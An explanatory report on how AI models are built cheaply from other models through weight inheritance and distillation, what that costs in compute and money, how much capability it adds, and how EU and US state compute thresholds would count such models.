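# Regulating AI models built cheaply from other models

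## How a model is built from other models

A derived model is an AI model that a developer makes from other models, by starting from an existing model's trained parameters, training on text that other models wrote, or both. The practice is common in machine learning, but it has become a problem for lawmakers. Most laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) apply only to models whose training took a very large amount of computation, or to companies with very large revenue or spending. A derived model can be capable without meeting either condition. For example, a small company can download a strong model for free, pay several leading AI companies for a million worked answers, train the downloaded model on them, and own the result.

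### Pretraining, post-training and open weights

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a developer runs the model over trillions of tokens and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the token that actually came next more probable. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining on about 36 trillion tokens: about 30 trillion of general text, then about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, then hundreds of billions from long documents.

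Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on examples of good answers, and mainly teaches the form an answer should take. Preference tuning pushes the model towards answers that are rated highly by another model trained to predict human preferences. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program marks them, for instance by running a unit test on code. The line between pretraining and fine-tuning is less clear than the names suggest. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that both use the same operations and differ only in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect.

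Pretraining takes much longer than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained a 32-billion-parameter model for about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 AI chips, then spent about 9 days on post-training, including repeat runs to find good settings.

A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can run and modify it. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the results of all the model's pretraining for free. The Qwen3 models, for example, are open-weight under a permissive licence. Customers of a closed model can only send it questions through the owner's service. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

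### Two kinds of derivation

A developer can derive a model by inheriting weights, which means copying the parameters of a base model and training them further. The new model has the same architecture as its base and, after a short fine-tune, most of the same knowledge. Researchers often use "base model" only for a model fresh from pretraining, but for regulation it is more useful to include any trained model whose weights a developer starts from, because many developers start from a model that someone else has already post-trained.

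The other way is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer doesn't need the teacher's parameters, and the student can differ from the teacher in size and design. In the simplest version, the student trains on the teacher's text. A richer version also uses the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Qwen's team had its smaller models write answers, then trained them to bring their probabilities for each token closer to those of a larger Qwen model. The whole distillation process took a tenth of the GPU-hours of the team's full post-training procedure (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). A company has access to these probabilities for its own models, but a paying customer of a closed model usually does not, so distillation from another company's model mostly uses text.

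A developer can use both routes, and the cheap way to build a capable model combines them. A model's lineage is the record of which weights and which models' outputs went into it. The lineage of a model with one base and four teachers has five entries.

### The build, step by step

The developer first picks an open-weight base model based on its quality, its licence and whether the company can afford to run a model of that size. The choice is sometimes limited by which versions have been released. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba never released the purely pretrained version of its 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so anyone building on that model has to start from the post-trained version.

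Next, the developer assembles questions in mathematics, coding, science and whatever else the model is for, and sends them to several frontier models, asking for the reasoning as well as the answer. In *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that no single teacher model is best in every domain, so a student model with only one teacher inherits that teacher's weaknesses. But each teacher has a recognisable style of reasoning, a student can fail to absorb a style far from its own, and careless mixing can pass on several models' errors at once. They therefore weight each teacher's answer separately for each question, giving it more weight when the other teachers' reasoning agrees with it, when it raises the student's confidence in the correct result, and when the text is not too improbable under the student model.

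Cruder filters are common. Qwen's team used an older model to remove questions that no program could easily check, and questions the older model could already answer correctly without reasoning step by step. They then collected several answers to each remaining question from another model. They dropped any answer that reached a wrong result, repeated itself at length, looked like guesswork, reasoned towards one conclusion and stated another, switched language partway, or was too similar to the questions set aside for testing. Checking takes almost no effort in mathematics, as *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) observes, because a short function can compare the final answer with the known one. No such function exists for open-ended questions, so developers end up trusting another model's grade.

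Then the fine-tuning itself. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) writes the objective compactly: for each question x, with the teacher's reasoning r and final answer y, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to make

−Σ log p_θ(r, y | x)

as small as possible, which amounts to making the teacher's text as probable as possible for the student. This does not always go smoothly. When Mistral, a French AI company, fine-tuned the smallest of the reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026) on such examples, the model rambled, repeated itself and sometimes never stopped writing. Training it on a larger Mistral model's probabilities reduced the problem.

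The last step is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the usual method, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one question, a program scores each answer, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If every answer is wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. Fine-tuning comes first mainly so that the model can get some answers right. The set of tasks can be small. Qwen's team used 3,995, chosen to be as hard as possible while still being ones the model could solve.

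### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of operations that went into training a model, and the unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The standard estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. Hence:

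- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- compute for generating text ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The word "active" is needed because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method note behind a widely used database of AI models, also counts only the active parameters when calculating training compute for such models. Each additional pass over the same data counts in full. Both formulas leave out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but this is a small share of the total unless the text is very long.

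Regulators have adopted the estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, include the training formula in an annex, and the Commission accepts any estimate accurate to within 30%.

### An example model

Suppose a base model has 32 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the same figures as Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model. A developer fine-tunes it in a single pass on one million filtered answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total.

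| Part of the build | Working | Compute | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base (someone else paid) | 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about $9.6 million |
| Buying the answers | 10 billion tokens at $15 per million | done on the teachers' side | $150,000 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 6 × 32 billion × 10 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | about $2,700 |

Fine-tuning adds less than 0.03% to the compute used to train the base model. Both rows have the same number of parameters, so their compute differs only by the number of training tokens, which is 10 billion for fine-tuning and 36 trillion for the base model, a ratio of 1 to 3,600.

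The prices rest on three assumptions. The first is that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or 41% of the chip's peak, which Meta's engineers measured in one configuration of the largest training run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At that speed the fine-tune takes roughly 1,300 GPU-hours, under a day on 64 chips. The second is that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the figure Ettinger and colleagues use and the middle of the market Epoch AI describes, where prices range from $1.50 to $3. The third is a price of $15 per million tokens, a round number for a frontier model. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) lists $10 for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, which would lower the cost of the answers to $100,000.

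Some of these assumptions are optimistic. Olmo 3's pretraining ran at closer to 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, based on its published tokens and GPU-hours, and at that rate the fine-tune needs about 1,900 hours. One pass over the data may also be too few. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also starts with a million examples but makes four passes over them, which here would raise the added compute to 0.11% of the base model's. If a filter rejects half of the teachers' answers, generating enough of them costs twice as much. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that trial runs and failures took more than 91% of the GPU-hours in every post-training stage of Olmo 3. A developer with the same share of trial runs and failures would spend about $30,000 on chips for the fine-tuning. Even with all of these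 corrections, the new work is tiny compared with training the base model.

It can also be much cheaper. *DRT* (2026) trains a model to reason about images and text in fewer words. The whole pipeline cost about $13,200, including reinforcement learning. Only about $670 of that went to the teacher, because the project bought 42 million tokens of output, compared with 10 billion in the example.

Reinforcement learning would add more to the example's cost than the fine-tuning did. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues count 96,561 GPU-hours of preference tuning and reinforcement learning after the fine-tune, or about $193,000 at $2 an hour. The model's practice answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 87% of the energy used in this phase, while the chips that updated the model's weights sat idle about three-quarters of the time.

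The number of hours is an unreliable guide to the number of FLOP. The updates covered about 18.7 billion tokens, and by the two formulas, writing those tokens once and training on them once takes about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is a minimum, since the model may have written a good deal of text that was never used in the updates. If all 96,561 hours had run at the full rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the total would be 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is the upper limit. Reinforcement learning on this scale would therefore add between 0.07% and 2% to the compute of the example's base model, and bring the developer's total spending to around $350,000 before trial runs.

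The finished model's total compute depends on what is counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer does or buys, including queries to other companies' models, and generally exempting open resources that the developer got free from others. If the teachers have 100 billion active parameters (a guess, since frontier companies rarely publish the number), writing the answers took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the example without reinforcement learning comes to about 4 × 10²¹ by this method. Including the base model's compute makes the total more than 1,700 times larger. Neither total includes the compute used to train the teachers, which may be the source of much of the new ability. The developer has spent a few hundred thousand dollars and may have almost no revenue. It is an open question which rule,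 if any, should apply to this model.

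## How much capability distillation and post-training add

Regulators could ignore post-training that costs a few hundred thousand dollars if it added only a little capability. In public experiments, the gain depends heavily on the starting model. Training on stronger models' answers can raise a weak model's test scores by ten points or more, but typically adds only two or three points to a strong model's scores. The best evidence comes from subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

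### The first distilled reasoning models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also published six smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on R1's answers, without reinforcement learning. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (Kim, Cho and Han, 2026) lists scores for R1 and three of the smaller models on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter model 72.6%, the 7-billion model 55.5% and the 1.5-billion model 28.9%. The 32-billion model came close to R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but was not much cheaper to run because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token.

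Within weeks, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues released s1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on only about 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from Google's Gemini. It solved more than half of the same exam, up from about a quarter before fine-tuning. A thousand examples can't teach much new mathematics, so they more likely taught the model to make fuller use of what it had learned in pretraining. If so, much of the credit belongs to whoever paid to train the base model.

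Small models have improved a good deal since then. Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model, also distilled, scores 73.8% on that exam, slightly above the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. It scores six points below that model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Training methods have also changed. According to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, large-scale reinforcement learning became central in 2025, and by 2026 developers were training many specialist models and merging them back into one.

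### Several teachers

The multi-teacher experiment by Cui and colleagues, whose weighting method the previous section described, used only 200 mathematics problems, about half of them prealgebra. Four open models of 32 to 72 billion parameters each wrote solutions to the problems. The team then fine-tuned students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters using two Nvidia A100 chips. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's score rose from 77.2% to 82.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 30.3% to 46.4% on GPQA-Diamond.

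The second gain is surprising because the training data contained no science. The student may have learned to reason longer before choosing an option, and it started barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A Llama student gained less than six points on the same test. The method also mattered, since ordinary distillation left the Qwen student slightly worse at GPQA-Diamond than before.

Kim and colleagues used two teacher models, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking. Each teacher solved a problem, pointed out gaps and errors in the other's reasoning, and wrote an improved solution, for two rounds. The share of correct mathematics solutions rose from 64.1% to 83.5%, and of working programs from 52.3% to 73.9%. Two judge models then scored every step, and an algorithm combined the best steps from both teachers into a single chain of reasoning. Of 2,694 problems with a wrong solution before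 the steps were combined, 528 had a correct one afterwards. The student models trained on 50,000 of the resulting examples.

| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5-billion student | 22.0 → 35.1 | 16.9 → 27.2 | 32.9 → 39.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 36.8 → 42.2 | 33.2 → 37.3 | 40.1 → 42.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65.6 → 70.3 | 54.2 → 57.4 | 55.9 → 58.7 |
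| Qwen3, 30 billion | 70.9 → 73.2 | 62.6 → 65.9 | 65.8 → 67.2 |
| R1 (teacher) | 70.0 | 63.5 | 71.5 |

The gains shrink as the starting model gets stronger. The largest student gained 2.3 points on the AIME, less than one question on a 30-question test. The smallest gained 13 points with two strong teachers and an elaborate filter. But an earlier project, ProRL, had already taken the same model to about the same score, 33.3%, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and no new teachers.

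Combining several teachers can be inexpensive. For *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Apple and Duke University used reinforcement learning to turn copies of one base model into specialists in areas such as mathematics, instruction following and multi-step tasks. They compared four ways of distilling the specialists into a single student. The simplest is fine-tuning the student on the specialists' correct answers. The most elaborate is on-policy distillation, which uses the teachers' probabilities to correct the student's own answers, as with Qwen's smaller models.

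All four students performed about equally well. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the base model scored 27.1% on the 2024 AIME, the best specialist scored 41.2%, and the four students scored between 41.0% and 42.5%. But on-policy distillation took 14.8 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning in one set of tasks and 23.1 times as many in another. The team also re-ran four published comparisons in which on-policy training had done better, and its advantage shrank in every one once the fine-tuning had clean data and a well-chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Changing the learning rate alone could change fine-tuning's score by up to 11.3 points.

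This is good news for a developer who buys answers from closed models, because fine-tuning on text is the only one of the four methods that doesn't need the teacher's probabilities. However, on tests outside the specialists' subjects, the fine-tuned student lost 3.0 points on average in the first set of tasks, compared with 0.8 for on-policy training. The student also had an advantage in the main comparison, because every teacher had been developed from the student's own base model. It would not have that advantage with teachers from other companies.

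### What reasoning text costs

Teachers that write out their reasoning produce much longer answers, so training a student on them takes more compute. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, asked whether that extra compute would be better used to train a larger student. They had one teacher, Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter model, answer the same prompts once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one kind of answer or the other, and scored them on 18 benchmarks.

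Student models trained on reasoning usually outperformed students of the same size trained on ordinary answers. With 1.3 million general-purpose examples, the 14-billion-parameter student averaged 74.7% on open-ended mathematics after training on reasoning and 53.6% after training on ordinary answers. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning also outperformed the 14-billion-parameter student trained on ordinary answers.

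At equal compute the result mostly reversed, and students trained on ordinary answers did better, because the reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times longer. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on ordinary answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning answers, with a fifth of the training compute. Reasoning caught up only on open-ended tasks, and only in students of 7 billion parameters or more. Training on ordinary answers first, then on reasoning answers for the last quarter of the examples, gave most of the benefit on open-ended mathematics with much less compute.

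For regulators, the comparison shows that added compute is a poor guide to added capability, even within a single experiment. Two developers can use the same base model, teacher and number of questions, yet one may use many times more compute only because its teacher wrote longer answers.

### Can a student beat all its teachers?

A student model can in principle surpass its teacher, but none of these experiments clearly shows one doing so. Cui and colleagues report that their student surpasses individual teachers, but in ratings for qualities such as insight and completeness, not in test accuracy. The 30-billion-parameter student of Kim and colleagues beats R1 on mathematics and programming, but the model they started from already beat R1 on all three mathematics tests, so the new training took it past R1 only in programming. The student remains four points behind R1 on GPQA-Diamond, and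 the main comparison has no score for the other teacher, Gemini.

In other studies, the students fell short of their teachers or roughly matched them. Boizard and colleagues report no student average as high as the teacher's. On open-ended mathematics, the best student scored 81.3% and the teacher 92.1%. Xie and colleagues' merged students recovered nearly all of the specialists' gains but did not clearly exceed them.

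*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) goes further and concludes that a student "inherits its teacher's ceiling", though elsewhere it calls the teacher "a reference point, not a ceiling". Chaganti fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 401 news articles that a larger model had summarised and labelled. With an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as teacher, the student's summaries passed 75.1% of quality checks, up from 56.3% before training. With a non-reasoning teacher of the same size, they passed only 56.9%, practically no gain. The teachers scored 88.6% and 68.8% respectively. These results are good evidence that the choice of teacher matters, but weak evidence for a general ceiling, because they come from one tiny student on one task. Without fine-tuning, the student scored 70.2%, above the weaker teacher, when its prompt included two or three examples.

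There is reason to expect a limit, since a student that perfectly reproduced its teacher's text would be only as good as that text. But a developer can make the text better than the teacher, provided it can tell good answers from bad. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. In four attempts it will get at least one right with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If the developer discards the wrong answers, the student learns only from correct solutions, even though the teacher usually fails. Using several teachers helps further when they fail on different problems, and the 528 solutions that Kim and colleagues repaired by stitching are direct evidence of this.

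Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because it rewards the student for succeeding, not for imitating a teacher. For comparison, Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model on all the subjects at once, with no teacher. It scored 45.3% on the 2024 AIME, four percentage points above the best specialist, but its lead across all the target subjects was too small to distinguish from noise.

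For a time in 2024, Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was ahead of the larger Claude Opus. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert attributes much of this to skilful distillation from Opus inside the company. This is an outsider's account, but it fits how a model can outperform the models it learned from. A developer who starts from a strong base model, filters several teachers' answers and then adds reinforcement learning has three ways to surpass the teachers, and only the filtering depends on them.

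### Narrow scores and broad ability

A derived model can match a much larger one on a particular test and still be far less capable overall. Lu (2025) points out in *On-Policy Distillation* that small models with strong training often beat larger general models in the field they trained for. Sometimes a strong teacher isn't necessary. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, a study of financial reasoning for CTGT, a company that sells specialised models, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found that a model trained on its own outputs scored the same as one that learned from a more advanced Chinese model. CTGT's version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 83.6% on the finance test, ahead of the much more expensive Kimi K3 at 81.9%, but that doesn't make it the better model in general.

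Narrow training can also harm a model's performance on other tasks. When Boizard and colleagues trained students only on mathematics data, those that learned from reasoning did worse on general open-ended tasks than those that learned from ordinary answers, at every size. The gap was 23.6 points for the smallest student and 1.6 for the largest, so a larger base model seems to prevent most of the harm. Still, a regulator who sees only a derived model's mathematics score knows little about its other abilities.

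None of the experiments above tested whether distillation makes a model better at the skills that worry regulators most, which are carrying out cyberattacks and helping someone build a biological weapon. The closest benchmark is GPQA-Diamond, which has 19 biology questions, all about academic science.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents distillation as a safety problem and includes a section on reasoning text and cyber safety. O'Shei (2026) summarises OpenAI's experiment in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. After fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, student models trained on a teacher's exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries of it. O'Shei gives no scores, so the size of the difference is unclear, and skill at defence is only indirect evidence of skill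 at attack. Still, the result suggests that security skills pass from teacher to student much as mathematical skills do, and that hiding the reasoning weakens the transfer.

OpenAI has made its models' reasoning harder to get. In its own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer who can buy only final answers and summaries from the newest models may gain less from them than these experiments suggest, though developers can still get the full reasoning from open-weight teachers.

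### The dispute over how much it matters

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and is often cited as a sceptic about distillation, thinks it does help, but unevenly, and that it matters less than it used to. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a post from 2026, puts the main benefit early in post-training, where a million or so good answers can start a model off in a new domain. This is followed by more data, more filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. In that later stage the model must learn from its own attempts, so answers bought from another model are little use. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, distillation contributes a smaller share of the final performance. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, two open projects, struggled to make their recipes work with the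 strongest models available.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that frontier models' outputs are not the main driver of Chinese developers' progress, though it says those outputs are an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning.

The leading American companies disagree. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of large-scale copying and argues that competitors can gain powerful capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, describes capability passing to smaller student models "with minimal performance loss". That is too strong as a general description, given the ten-point gaps that Boizard and colleagues found. Both organisations also have a commercial interest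 in stopping such copying.

They could still be right that private pipelines do better than public experiments. The public studies mostly use small student models and at most about a million examples. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with the accused developers, and Lambert's February post estimates that these totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. Lambert accepts that so much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains the same model with and without data on that scale, so neither side can quantify the effect. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) reasonably urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

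Companies' defences against distillation may provide some evidence of how much it adds. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early signs that new methods had cut the data taken from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If distillation is as important as Anthropic believes, developers who relied on Claude should start to fall behind unless they find other models to learn from.

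Most of this dispute is about large developers with their own training pipelines. Lambert's February post acknowledges that distillation can produce "massive performance boosts" for a developer who lacks a full pipeline in some area, and a small company lacks one in nearly every area. Lambert also warns that fine-tuning on bought answers leaves a model far behind the best open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, but a company can avoid that gap by starting from such a model's weights.

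## What compute thresholds count

The EU and the US states define a model's total training compute differently, but the example model stays below the line under both definitions.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use training compute to decide which models are general-purpose. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. A law could instead list the dangerous capabilities it covers, but the Commission considered a precise list unworkable even for identifying general-purpose models, because capabilities and uses vary too much. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach for now.

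Developers can also estimate the compute for a large training run before it starts, because they have to plan the run and reserve chips for it. Capability tests are only possible once there is a model to test. The Commission expects developers to estimate compute in advance. A developer that learns its model will cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if training is still under way.

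The other reason is that compute has tracked capability. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper behind the FLOP formula, found that a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, provided the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. But the paper compared models trained from scratch by similar methods. A developer who trains on a frontier model's answers gets better data for the same number of operations, and the formula doesn't measure data quality.

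### The thresholds

| Law | Line | What follows from crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | 10²³ FLOP | The Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose, which brings documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk, which adds duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |
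| California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The model is a frontier model under state law |

The three state laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and their heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue. The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

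The EU's threshold also dates from 2023, and the Commission can change it without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. When the Commission proposed wider changes to EU digital law in November 2025, the technology lobby group CCIA complained to Euronews (2025) that the package had failed to raise an "outdated compute threshold". An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

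The rules for calculating the total also appear to be unchanged. In April 2026 the European Commission's Q&A page still described the July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### What goes into the EU's sum

Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Annex A.1 applies this rule to particular cases. A developer who starts from existing weights has to include the compute that trained them, and one who merges several models has to include the compute used for each one. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count because they change the parameters.

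The computation used to generate synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model produces for use in training, counts if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the computation for all 100. The rule does not depend on who ran the model that generated the data, so on a plain reading it covers answers bought from another company. It would also cover the practice answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning.

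The Commission lets developers leave out several other costs:

- training the teacher models used in distillation
- training the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model
- failed experiments whose only product is a lesson for the researchers
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

The Commission justifies the last exemption on the grounds that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. But read literally, the exemption would let a developer who buys a million answers publish them and then exclude the compute used to generate them from its total.

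This broad count applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. For the lower threshold of 10²³, a developer counts only computation that directly updates the model's parameters, which excludes generating synthetic data.

### What goes into the states' sum

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A court would probably exclude the compute used to generate it with a teacher model, because that isn't training the student model in the ordinary sense, but the definition doesn't expressly limit the total to the items it lists.

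California's definition of a frontier developer is narrower still, covering only a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. If a small company downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it for a day, the resulting model exceeds the threshold. But on the natural reading, the company is not a frontier developer, because someone else used nearly all the compute. The result is probably the same in New York, which amended its RAISE Act to largely match California's law and dropped a clause on distilled models.

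### The example model under each count

The table shows totals for the example build, with its 10 billion tokens of bought answers, plus reinforcement learning on the scale of Olmo 3's. The reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all the range in the totals.

| Count | What it includes | Total in FLOP | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ | Base, teachers' answers, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 6.9–7.1 × 10²⁴ | about 70% |
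| California, 10²⁶, whole model | Base, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 6.9–7.1 × 10²⁴ | about 7% |
| California, 10²⁶, developer's own compute | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 0.007–0.14 × 10²⁴ | under 0.2% |

The EU result doesn't depend on the guess that the teachers have 100 billion active parameters. They would each need roughly 150 trillion before generating their answers brought total compute to the 10²⁵ threshold. If the true total were 30% above the estimate, the largest error the Commission allows, it would still be about 9.2 × 10²⁴.

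To cross the compute threshold by buying more answers, the developer would have to buy and train on about 7.5 trillion tokens, which would cost more than $110 million at the example's price of $15 per million.

The choice of base model matters much more. Pretraining Qwen3's largest model took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it has only 22 billion active parameters. Switching to this stronger base would reduce the total by almost a third. If the base model itself exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold, the derived model would too. But under the Commission's guidelines, the developer normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

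### Adding the teachers' own training

No rule counts the compute used to train the teacher models. The Commission expressly excludes it, and California's definition covers only the training of the model itself and of the model it started from. Lawmakers could in principle include it.

Counting the teachers' training would greatly increase the total. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic disclosed in late 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. If the example's four teachers took 10²⁶ FLOP each, adding their training would raise the total from 7 × 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²⁶, which is 40 times the EU's threshold and four times the states'.

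However, such a rule would count some training more than once. If two of the teachers came from the same pretraining run, the rule would count that run twice. Anyone who later trained a model on the student's answers would have to count the student's whole total plus the compute of any other teachers, so the figure would grow with each generation even if nobody did much new computation.

Developers also couldn't calculate the sum reliably. Frontier companies rarely publish their training compute, and Anthropic has disclosed only a ceiling for most of its models, not a figure for each. Guessing the teachers' size does little harm under the present rules because generating their answers takes a small part of the total compute, but under the new rule the teachers' own training would make up almost all of it.

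The rule would also cover an enormous number of projects. All of Gemini's training compute would count toward the s1 model because s1 was trained on about a thousand examples from Gemini. The same would be true of a student project that bought $20 worth of Gemini's answers. Public web pages now contain a lot of text written by chatbots, so a strict version of the rule would cover nearly every new language model.

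A less strict rule could count only each student's share of the teacher's training compute. Suppose a teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and generates 10¹⁵ tokens for all its users over its lifetime. A developer who bought 10 billion of those tokens would add 1/100,000 of the teacher's training compute, or 10²¹ FLOP, to the student's total. That is about half of what the fine-tuning took. Counting by share would therefore make almost no difference to which developers are covered, whereas counting the teacher's compute in full would cover almost everyone who has used a frontier model's output. Regulators could exempt the smallest projects by setting a minimum purchase, but the rule would then depend mostly on the number of tokens bought rather than on the teacher's training compute.

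### Too many models and too few

Low thresholds cover many models even when the compute used to train teacher models isn't counted. When the Commission set its threshold for general-purpose models at 10²³ FLOP in 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. More models pass higher thresholds as chips get cheaper and training budgets grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (90% confidence intervals). By April 2026, Bertuzzi was reporting that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months.

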